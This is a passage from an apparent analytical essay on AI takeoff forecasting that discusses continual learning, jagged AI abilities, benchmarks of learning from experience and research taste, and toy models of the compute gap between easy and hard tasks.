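Patel also expects copies of an AI to pool what they learn, whereas a bookkeeper's experience stays with the bookkeeper. A million copies working in different firms could combine their lessons, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thinks such an AI might quickly become a superintelligence without better algorithms. In Aschenbrenner's argument, copying multiplies the amount of work an AI can do, but with pooling it would also make each copy more capable. Pooling requires firms to let lessons from their offices reach their competitors, and some would refuse.

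### A steep stretch in a smooth curve

A task-fraction model can include a gating ability. Let *F* be the share of tasks that AI could do if it had the ability, and let *q* be the proportion of those tasks that need it. AI can do (1 − *q*)*F* of all tasks before the ability arrives and *F* afterwards. If 60% of tasks need continual learning, the jump looks like this:

| Tasks AI could do with continual learning | Tasks it can do just before | Jump, in percentage points |
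|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 18 |
| 60% | 24% | 36 |
| 90% | 36% | 54 |

The jump is larger if the ability arrives late, because by then AI has the other skills for more of the waiting tasks.

The ability could also improve by degrees. Some jobs need only a memory of last week's instructions, while others need years of accumulated judgement. If *g* is the share of the waiting tasks for which AI already learns well enough, then

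$$f=F\,\bigl[1-q(1-g)\bigr]$$

Suppose that *F* rises in a straight line from 10% to 100% over four orders of magnitude of effective compute, *q* is 60%, and *g* rises from zero to one during the middle two. Over the first order of magnitude, the share of tasks AI can do rises by only 9 points, from 4% to 13%. Over the next two it rises to 77.5%, or about 32 points for each. At the current growth rate of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, those two orders of magnitude take 14 months. The curve has no jump, but extrapolating from its early part would badly underestimate the later rise.

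This example assumes that more compute improves continual learning. If continual learning needs a new method instead, the steep stretch begins when someone finds it, and compute trends are of little use for predicting when that will happen. Davidson's model leaves out this possibility.

The steep stretch can also disappear because of how a forecaster counts tasks. Rewriting a transcript at a quality of 5 out of 10 may count as a task AI can perform, but it probably doesn't meet Davidson's standard of a task AI could "readily automate". A forecaster who counts mediocre work will report that AI can perform a high fraction of tasks long before employers can replace anyone.

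### Patel's later view

Even in June, Patel expected plenty of notice before a company solved continual learning. Developers release new features quickly, so he expected a broken early version first, rather than a sudden announcement that the problem was solved.

By December, when Patel (2025) wrote *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the gradual path had become his main forecast. He compares continual learning to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, and developers are still improving it. He expects some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

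He doesn't expect the first company with the feature to dominate the market either, because users would soon work out how it was built and rivals would copy it. Pooling would also have diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to meet many problems that the others haven't. He suggests that the benefit might follow a power law. For instance, if every tenfold increase in copies halved the errors, an AI that made 100 errors with one copy at work would make about 12 with a thousand copies and about 2 with a million.

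If continual learning improves over ten years, and different jobs need different amounts of it, the predicted steep rise in automation may be hard to distinguish from ordinary gradual automation.

Patel still thinks most firms get little from AI because its abilities are limited, rather than because firms are slow to adopt it. Firms hire new people all the time, and an AI with human-like abilities would be easier to hire than a person because it could read the company's messages and files in minutes. As evidence, he said AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, judging by You and Bye's revenue figures.

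He expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. By August 2026, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed $100 billion. The missing ability has therefore held back earnings less than he expected, at least in software. He had noted in June that coding might be an exception, because it is mostly text and written summaries therefore preserve more of what matters.

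### Memory, notes and retraining as substitutes

AI doesn't have to learn as people do if something else gives employers a similar result. The simplest substitute is to keep the whole conversation in the model's context. Patel found that after he rewrote a bad paragraph, a model made better suggestions for the next one, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. Summaries can preserve some of it but can also omit the important part, as when Claude Code undid an optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

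Developers have since worked on that weakness. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can search earlier messages and tool outputs for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. Performance also depends heavily on the surrounding software. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive games. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Much of the apparent inability to learn within a game was therefore a failure to retain earlier work, though a game is still far shorter than six months in a job.

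Frequent retraining could replace some of what continuous learning would provide. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents might do jobs, then send back what they learned to a central model that is trained on it in batches. Copies could pool their experience this way even if none of them learned continuously. Patel objects that much of this knowledge is too local to justify a training run. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for. But Patel thinks it isn't worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, then another for its next small task.

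He also sees a clue in AI companies' purchases of simulated workplaces, where models practise using web browsers and Excel. These purchases would be wasteful if models could soon learn such skills on the job. This is weak evidence about when continual learning will arrive, because a company that expected it in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel now.

Some people who expect a fast takeoff reply that automated AI researchers will solve continual learning themselves. Patel finds it "super implausible" that AI without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. METR's later findings at Anthropic partly support each side, since AI had sped up research without human-like learning, but the most important advances still required people.

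AI has acquired general understanding, reasoning, and the ability to learn from a few examples, each of which people had thought might be enough for AGI. One can infer that it will acquire continual learning too. Patel infers that something else will then turn out to be missing, and he expects to be naming new obstacles in 2030. If he is right, the "huge discontinuity" he expects from continual learning should be smaller. For example, if 60% of tasks need continual learning and half of those also need another missing ability, solving continual learning would make at most 30% of all tasks newly automatable.

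### Measuring improvement with experience

Researchers test whether an AI is learning by comparing the same system with and without earlier experience, because a score can also rise when a new model is better than the last one.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game they were unlikely to have memorised. The models received the rules and could take notes. In the July experiments, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 plays, far below that of an expert who achieved 20 of 21 objectives. The models seldom tried different decks of cards and took about 2.1 points of avoidable "fatigue" a round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. A strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed one later helped more.

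That result is now out of date. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model gets eight practice plays and then two scored plays, of which only the better one counts. Epoch AI also runs the model with only two plays and no practice. The learning score is the difference between the two results. In July these scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI had already stopped running 18 plays because the extra practice made little difference.

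Total scores have risen even faster, but they are harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises an October update, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card so that players couldn't substitute one trick for broader skill.

Auditors at Generality Labs objected that the set-up might understate what models can learn. They found the models' notes contradictory and full of irrelevant anecdotes, and suggested forcing the models to reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping useful notes as part of the ability being tested. An employer, though, would care whether the whole system improves, even if that takes outside help with the notes.

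Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, used work with hidden patterns that a system could discover only through experience. In one of six domains, it answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, some of the names and formats change, so it also has to discard old knowledge. Gain is the improvement from experience as a share of the room for improvement:

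$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score with experience}-\text{score without}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 afresh and 55 with experience has a gain of 25%, about the best that anyone achieved.

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
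| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Keeps the whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Writes its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Writes its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for notes and ACE, but Mem0 matched the plain history on gain when both used GPT-5.4. Systems often persisted in early mistakes despite feedback. Results also varied by domain: Claude Code had a gain of 65.1% in sales prediction, while even the system with the highest overall gain learned little in poker, disease studies or work on an unfamiliar codebase. This looks more like an ability arriving in stages than one that is wholly absent, though the tests used models from the first half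 of 2026.

How much memory helps also depends on how repetitive the work is. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. The reusable sequences clearly separated better memory designs from worse ones. On ordinary sequences, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse.

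Experience can make AI faster without making its final work better. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its files and conversation, and the other started each problem afresh. After a quarter of the time, the experienced versions led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced versions were still ahead. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished slightly worse with experience, on average. Most comparisons used only one pair of runs, so small differences are weak evidence, but the early lead appeared for all five agents.

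The closest test to an actual job is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 workplace projects of five linked assignments each. An agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. With feedback and one chance to revise, Claude Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments but completed only 23% of projects. Most of that decline comes from having to pass five times in a row. Among projects that reached them, the second to fifth assignments had pass rates of 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. The researchers say that measuring how much retained knowledge contributes would require a matched run in which the agent's memory is reset before each project.

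None of the systems in the last four studies changed its underlying model as it worked. Updating a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, could preserve experience that is hard to write down, but it can also overwrite older skills. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls this loss of older skills "totally curable".

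## The view that uneven abilities leave no single threshold

Solving continual learning would not make AI employable everywhere if AI had other serious weaknesses that were fading at different rates. AI's abilities are jagged, meaning that they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, trace the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The frontier is the boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly, and it often doesn't match people's sense of what is easy or hard.

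People have uneven abilities too, but employers have built jobs around the combinations of abilities that people usually have. Anyone who can write a good legal brief can almost certainly copy a document without inventing footnotes, so employers don't test for that. An AI that can write the brief may still invent footnotes when it copies a document.

Uneven abilities are a problem for any forecast based on a single milestone, because by the time AI can do the hardest part of a job, it may have been far above human level at everything else for years.

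### Five abilities improving at different rates

Suppose a research analyst's job needs five abilities, and a score of 100 in any of them matches a competent professional. The AI's score in each ability rises at a constant rate.

| Ability | Score now | Points gained a year | Years to reach 100 | Score after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 40 | 0.25 | 410 |
| Data analysis | 80 | 20 | 1 | 240 |
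| Writing | 70 | 15 | 2 | 190 |
| Using office software | 50 | 12.5 | 4 | 150 |
| Choosing what to investigate | 40 | 7.5 | 8 | 100 |
| Average | 66 | 19 | 1.8 | 218 |

The strongest ability passes human level in three months, the average in 1.8 years and the weakest in eight years. When the average passes, three of the five abilities are still below the human level of 100. Faster progress in coding would make the average pass sooner but would not change the replacement date, unless better coding also sped up research on the other abilities. Doubling the slowest rate would bring replacement forward by four years.

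Milestones can also arrive in an unexpected order. The AI's average reaches 200, twice the professional's level, after about seven years, a year before the AI can do the whole job. If a forecaster defined superintelligence as an average of 200 and dated human-level AI by the weakest ability, Bostrom's takeoff would have a negative length.

The dates for the strongest and weakest abilities depend only on where the human level is, but the date for the average also depends on how the scale is spaced. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no scale of AI ability on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. When the average in the example reaches 100, coding is 62 points above the professional's level and choosing what to investigate is 47 points below it. If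 Lewis is right, nobody can say whether the lead in coding makes up for the shortfall in choosing what to investigate.

### Scoring the whole profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring an AI's profile of abilities directly. It defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of human ability tests.

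| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. If the total score kept rising as fast as it did between those two models, it would reach 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten ability scores didn't change, so extrapolating each ability separately gives no date for reaching 100. The zero for memory is probably out of date, since newer models have begun to improve with practice in some tests.

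No ability can earn more than 10 points, so the total reflects weaknesses but not how far the strengths exceed human level. *A Definition of AGI* also warns that the score doesn't directly predict automation. For example, one test measures musical judgement, which a payroll clerk doesn't need.

Critics object to weighting the abilities equally. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that when scores are averaged, strength in one ability can hide the absence of another. An AI with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that an AI that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. These objections apply more to partial scores than to the definition, which requires all ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems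 in the 2025 study fail the definition because of this requirement.

### One researcher's own job

For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes in February 2026 trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from his workplace. He then forecast when AI would do each one well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Result | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
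| Rebuild the interactive website for GATE | A working site with wrong model results and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied survey data | After about 40 comments, still so many small errors that Ho would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article into two publishing systems | Main text copied into one system, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

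Ho finds writing the article much easier than building the website, but he expects AI to master the writing about a year later. The copying takes a person about two hours of tedious work. He thinks the order in which AI masters tasks depends on how much each task is worth and how well it suits reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises and training strengthens whatever succeeds. By his figures, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writers and editors with median pay of roughly $70,000. Total pay in software is therefore about nine times as large.

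A benchmark average would have given a different impression, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Ho argues that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks because researchers need to score them quickly.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. If AI became better than his colleagues at preparing podcast questions, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording. He thinks bottlenecks can keep shifting like this "surprisingly far". Three tasks and one person's judgement are weak evidence, and a more practised user might have got better results from the same models. Still, Ho judges success by whether he would use the work, which is closer to an employer's standard than most benchmarks are.

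### More than one order of difficulty

Ho's results also pose a problem for task-fraction models, since Davidson's model and GATE rank tasks in a single order of difficulty that ignores what developers choose to train for. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

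Suppose two companies train AI with the same effective compute, one mostly on coding problems and the other mostly on simulated office work. Each AI can do 50% of tasks, but the other can do only half of those same tasks, so an employer who buys both can automate 75%. A takeoff model with a single number for compute assigns 50% to each AI and cannot represent the difference in which tasks they can do.

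Some unevenness is easy to model. Ho cites a finding that METR's time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, though they grow at about the same rate. At two doublings a year, computer use is roughly three years behind. A modeller can represent a steady lag like this by giving those tasks a higher compute requirement, but that doesn't work if the lag keeps changing.

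*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, with the lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Uneven abilities may explain only part of this gap, because real work is messier than benchmark tasks and would probably yield shorter task lengths even if every ability improved together.

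### Better than experts at choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. The tested model described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks covered work such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip.

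Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay.

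The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models' speed at reaching expert-level results has therefore improved much faster than their ability to surpass those results.

The relation between taste and general ability also changed. Before GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. Anyone who had calibrated a one-number model on the earlier period would have badly underestimated the multiplier in the later one.

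Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings. In 88% of simulations, up from 51%, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast. The jagged profile is a reason to doubt that assumption.

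A model's multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude even across the eight tasks. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. None of the experts' submissions or the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component.

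Models did worse on tests of broader judgement during the same months. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on the better proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. METR added tasks that require judgement to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

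These tests used different models and different human comparisons, so they don't reliably measure the exact size of the gaps. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Opus 5.5 itself as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", even though the model can beat experts at choosing experiments for a fixed problem.

### Working around a weak ability

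Defenders of milestones can reply that an employer cares about the work as a whole. The Automated Coder milestone is defined by what a company would give up, so extraordinary speed can make up for mediocre judgement. In the five-ability example, if doubling one ability exactly makes up for halving another, the AI does better work overall than the analyst after 2.2 years, while two of its abilities are still well below 100. GATE's formula for combining tasks gives 2.5 years at its default setting. If the weakest ability limits the work as a whole, the figure is still eight years.

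An employer test therefore gives a definite date without requiring the AI to match people at everything. But the date varies by job, because strengths make up for weaknesses more easily in some jobs than others. A company might prefer AI to all its programmers years before a hospital would prefer it to all its administrators.

Several AIs can also divide the work, as the researcher and coding agent do in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn compared this pair with a single agent doing both jobs, using Opus 4.8 for every role. The multipliers were 0.84 for the pair and 0.80 for the single agent, a difference well within the margin of error. Both members of the pair were the same model, so the result is weak evidence about what a team with different strengths could do. A team can't supply an ability that all its members lack, but other software sometimes can, as when document retrieval partly makes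 up for a lack of memory.

Firms and workers can also change the job. Koren and colleagues model AI as a potential coworker that is good at a particular mix of tasks and takes some of a person's time to supervise. The person can shift effort towards whatever the AI does badly. A lawyer might leave drafting to AI and spend more time with clients, but would gain little if the job involves hardly any drafting. In the model, a small improvement in AI can greatly widen adoption near the point where AI first becomes worth using. The model therefore still has thresholds, but a separate one for each combination of worker and job. Redesigning jobs also means losing the easy integration that Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" depends on.

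## How far apart in compute are the easy and the hard tasks?

If each task has its own compute threshold, single-threshold models and task-fraction models disagree partly about how far apart those thresholds are. A wider spread gives AI that can do only the easier tasks more time to speed up progress on the rest.

### A toy calculation

As an illustration, suppose full automation is five orders of magnitude of effective compute away. Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year without AI's help and by three a year once AI can do every task. In between, it grows by 1 + 2*f* orders of magnitude a year, where *f* is the fraction of tasks AI can do. This fraction rises linearly from zero to one across the compute gap Δ.

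Before the gap begins, there are 5 − Δ orders to cover at one order a year. Inside the gap, each order adds 1/Δ to *f*, so

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{1+2f}{\Delta},\qquad \text{time from } f_1 \text{ to } f_2=\frac{\Delta}{2}\ln\frac{1+2f_2}{1+2f_1}$$

Crossing the whole gap takes 0.55Δ years, and the part from 20% to 100% takes 0.38Δ years. Full automation therefore arrives after 5 − 0.45Δ years.

| Gap, in orders of magnitude | AI can do 20% of tasks after | AI can do all tasks after | Years from 20% to 100% |
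|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a step) | 5 years | 5 years | 0 |
| 1 | 4.2 years | 4.5 years | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 |

With a single threshold, AI provides no help until the work is finished. If the easy and hard tasks are four orders of magnitude apart in compute, AI starts helping after one year, so the takeoff is slower but ends almost two years earlier.

The direction of this result is the same under any growth formula in which partly capable AI speeds progress up at least a little and never slows it down. The size of the effect is much less certain. If AI's contribution were 2*f*³ instead of 2*f*, AI that could do half of all tasks would add only a quarter of an order a year. With a gap of four orders, full automation would then come after 4.0 years and takeoff would last 2.2 years.

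### Fixing the start instead of the end

Suppose a forecaster is confident about where the climb begins, say one order of magnitude from today, but unsure where it ends. With a gap of Δ orders of magnitude, full automation arrives after 1 + 0.55Δ years. It takes one year for a step, which has no gap, 1.5 years for a gap of one order and 3.2 years for a gap of four. The takeoffs are as long as before, but a wider gap now delays full automation.

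Two people can agree that the gap is wide and draw opposite conclusions about dates. Someone who starts from the computation of a human brain is estimating the compute needed for the hardest tasks, so a wide gap means that useful AI comes sooner. For someone who starts from what today's AI can do, a wide gap means that full automation is further away. The second approach should become more reliable with time, because people will be able to examine AI that does 20% of tasks before they can examine AI that does all of them. Once AI has reached 20%, any new evidence for a wide gap is a reason to expect full automation later.

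Davidson's model behaves like the toy model when the upper end is fixed. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he reports that making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years, compared with 2.4 years in the toy model. His figure may be larger because early AI in his model also attracts investment, which the toy model leaves out. When Benzell and Fradkin shrank the gap in GATE, full automation also came slightly later.

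Keeping the start fixed is harder in Davidson's model, because its code also uses the size of the gap to space out the tasks below the 20% level. Suppose new evidence raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and leaves the 20% level at 10^32. The code then lowers the requirement for the easiest 5% of tasks from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. Although the evidence wasn't about those tasks, AI starts doing them sooner and the investment boom comes more than two years earlier. This offsets some of the delay from the harder tasks. A fair test would have to keep the whole lower part of the curve fixed.

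### Evidence about the size of the gap

Davidson's guess of four orders of magnitude is still the usual starting point, but the comparisons behind it in the *Takeoff speeds report* give very different estimates.

Some estimates measure how much compute it takes to improve at a single task. In the board game Go, about 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's AlphaGo, so crossing that range took four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. Starting from just below professional level would halve the distance. Davidson gets a similar answer by comparing people with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and he allows another factor of three for better "software", which together suggest a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.

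Comparisons between different kinds of task give larger numbers. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model but took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train. If some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of training and others need only GPT's, the gap is more than four orders of magnitude. Delayed feedback could make the gap even larger. If AI can learn an easy task from feedback that arrives within a second but has to wait a year for feedback on a hard one, the hard task would take a model of the same size about 30 million times as much computation to learn, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson reduces this to "more than five" because he expects developers to find quicker feedback for the hard tasks.

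The comparisons between tasks are closer to what the gap measures, so they deserve more weight than the comparisons involving Go or chimpanzees. They are also less reliable, since neither AlphaStar nor the first GPT did paid work. In METR's more recent time-horizon data, visual computer use is roughly three years behind the headline figures. If effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, three years of growth is about five orders of magnitude. Some of the lag probably reflects how much effort developers have put into each skill, and extra compute alone might not close it.

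Revenue growth suggests a narrower gap. Davidson noted in 2022 that the economic value of AI had been doubling with each tenfold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs. Between the start of 2025 and August 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled four times. If training compute stayed on Epoch AI's trend, it grew by a little over one order of magnitude in that period, so revenue doubled more than three times per tenfold increase. But revenue is a poor measure of what AI can do, because it also rises when firms adopt AI that was already good enough, and these two companies may have taken business from others.

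At the present rate, the widest gap Davidson considers plausible, eight orders of magnitude, would take 4.7 years to cross, before counting any extra help from AI. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from his model unless full automation required at least 10^38 FLOP. These calculations assume that there is a hardest task and that enough effective compute will eventually let AI do it.

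### A last task, or a long tail

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) compare economies with and without a hardest task. They divide work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in official job descriptions, and rank the pieces by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, the maximum complexity of the tasks machines can do grows exponentially, as in Moore's law.

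In their bounded scenarios, the automated share rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as in GATE, and reaches 100% after either 5 or 20 years. They took those dates from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In the unbounded scenario, task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail:

$$1-f=C^{-\lambda}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute *C* then automates the same proportion of the remaining tasks, set by *λ*. For example, two curves might both go from 20% to 40% of tasks automated over the first tenfold increase. On the long-tailed one, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the remaining tasks.

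| Orders of magnitude past the 20% level | Share automated, bounded | Share automated, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 8 | 100% | 92% |

The long-tailed curve takes about 15 orders of magnitude of compute to reach 99% automation and never reaches 100%, so a forecaster has to measure the gap to a lower endpoint, such as 90% or 99%. The choice of endpoint greatly changes the size of the gap. Korinek and Suh's own version is much slower. It starts with 61% of tasks automated and automates 1% of the remainder each year, so people would still be doing a tenth of all tasks after about 137 years.

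They also mix the two distributions to represent a burst of automation followed by a long tail of remaining tasks. For example, AI might quickly take over most office work while law or custom reserves some tasks for people. Judges and priests might keep much of their work even if AI could do it, so more compute would not shorten that part of the tail.

The argument for a bound is that a human brain performs only a finite amount of computation, which limits how much a machine should need to carry out a task. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by this amount, but Davidson's gap concerns the computation needed to train the AI. A task that a brain-sized machine could perform might still take an enormous training run to learn with current methods, so the brain's limits are weaker evidence for a bound on Davidson's scale.

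Davidson used to worry more that AI would automate 90% of tasks and then stall on the last 10%. He now expects AI that can do 90% of cognitive tasks to speed up research and attract so much investment that the rest follows fairly soon. Korinek and Suh's main scenarios leave this effect out, because in them technology improves at the same rate however much work machines do. With the long-tailed curve above and the toy model's growth rate, going from 90% to 99% would take eight orders of magnitude more compute, which is eight years without AI's help and 2.7 years with it.

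### When data are what AI lacks

A long tail can also appear because AI has too little experience with particular tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. For instance, a hospital that performs more operations has more recordings that a surgical robot could learn from. Machine productivity on a task rises with *D*^*η*, where *D* is the amount of relevant data and *η* is between zero and one, so each extra recording helps less than the one before.

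Firms use whichever is cheaper for a task, people or machines. "Automated" therefore means that machines actually do the work, a stricter condition than Davidson's requirement that they readily could. As long as tasks aren't too easy to substitute for one another, machines eventually take over almost everything. But if the stock of machines and chips stays fixed, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks only as a power of time:

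$$1-f\;\propto\;t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$$

When *η* is 0.2, the value the paper uses for illustration, the exponent is −1/4, so the human share halves whenever the time since the slow phase began grows 16-fold. If people still do 20% of tasks ten years into this phase, they would do 10% by year 160. If *η* were 0.5, they would reach 10% by year 20. The paper doesn't estimate *η*, so the formula gives the shape of the tail but not its duration.

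Automation is much faster early on, when the automated share rises almost linearly over time because machines are using data that had already accumulated. In one simulation, the slowdown becomes obvious only when about 95% of tasks are automated.

The assumption of a fixed stock of machines matters a lot. When Farboodi and colleagues let people invest in more machines, their model has a path to full automation in finite time, though they show this only for a simplified economy in which all tasks are alike. They suggest that the fixed version might describe a shorter period in which supply problems stop computing power from growing quickly. That doesn't describe 2026 well, since computing power for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. The power law is therefore better evidence that a shortage of data could produce a long tail than that a long tail will occur.

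Data from one task can also improve AI at another. In the simulations, stronger spillovers of this kind give automation a one-time boost but don't change its long-run pace. Which tasks the spillovers help can matter more than how strong they are. Suppose software work produces data that mainly improve AI at other software work. Investors then get a better return by putting more machines into software, which can delay automation elsewhere even though some of the data would be useful there. The compute gap between coding and office administration would then depend partly on where companies had chosen to use AI, which a single compute requirement for each task doesn't account for.

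### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful evidence would come from testing successive AI systems on the same large sample of real work, weighted by wages and judged by whether an employer could readily hand the task to AI. If going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes four orders of magnitude more compute, and the share rises by the same amount with each order, AI should gain 20 percentage points per order, or about 34 points a year at the current growth of effective compute. If it takes eight orders, AI would gain 17 points a year, and if it takes one, AI would reach 100% in about seven months. Once AI had reached 20%, a year or two of results would distinguish these cases.

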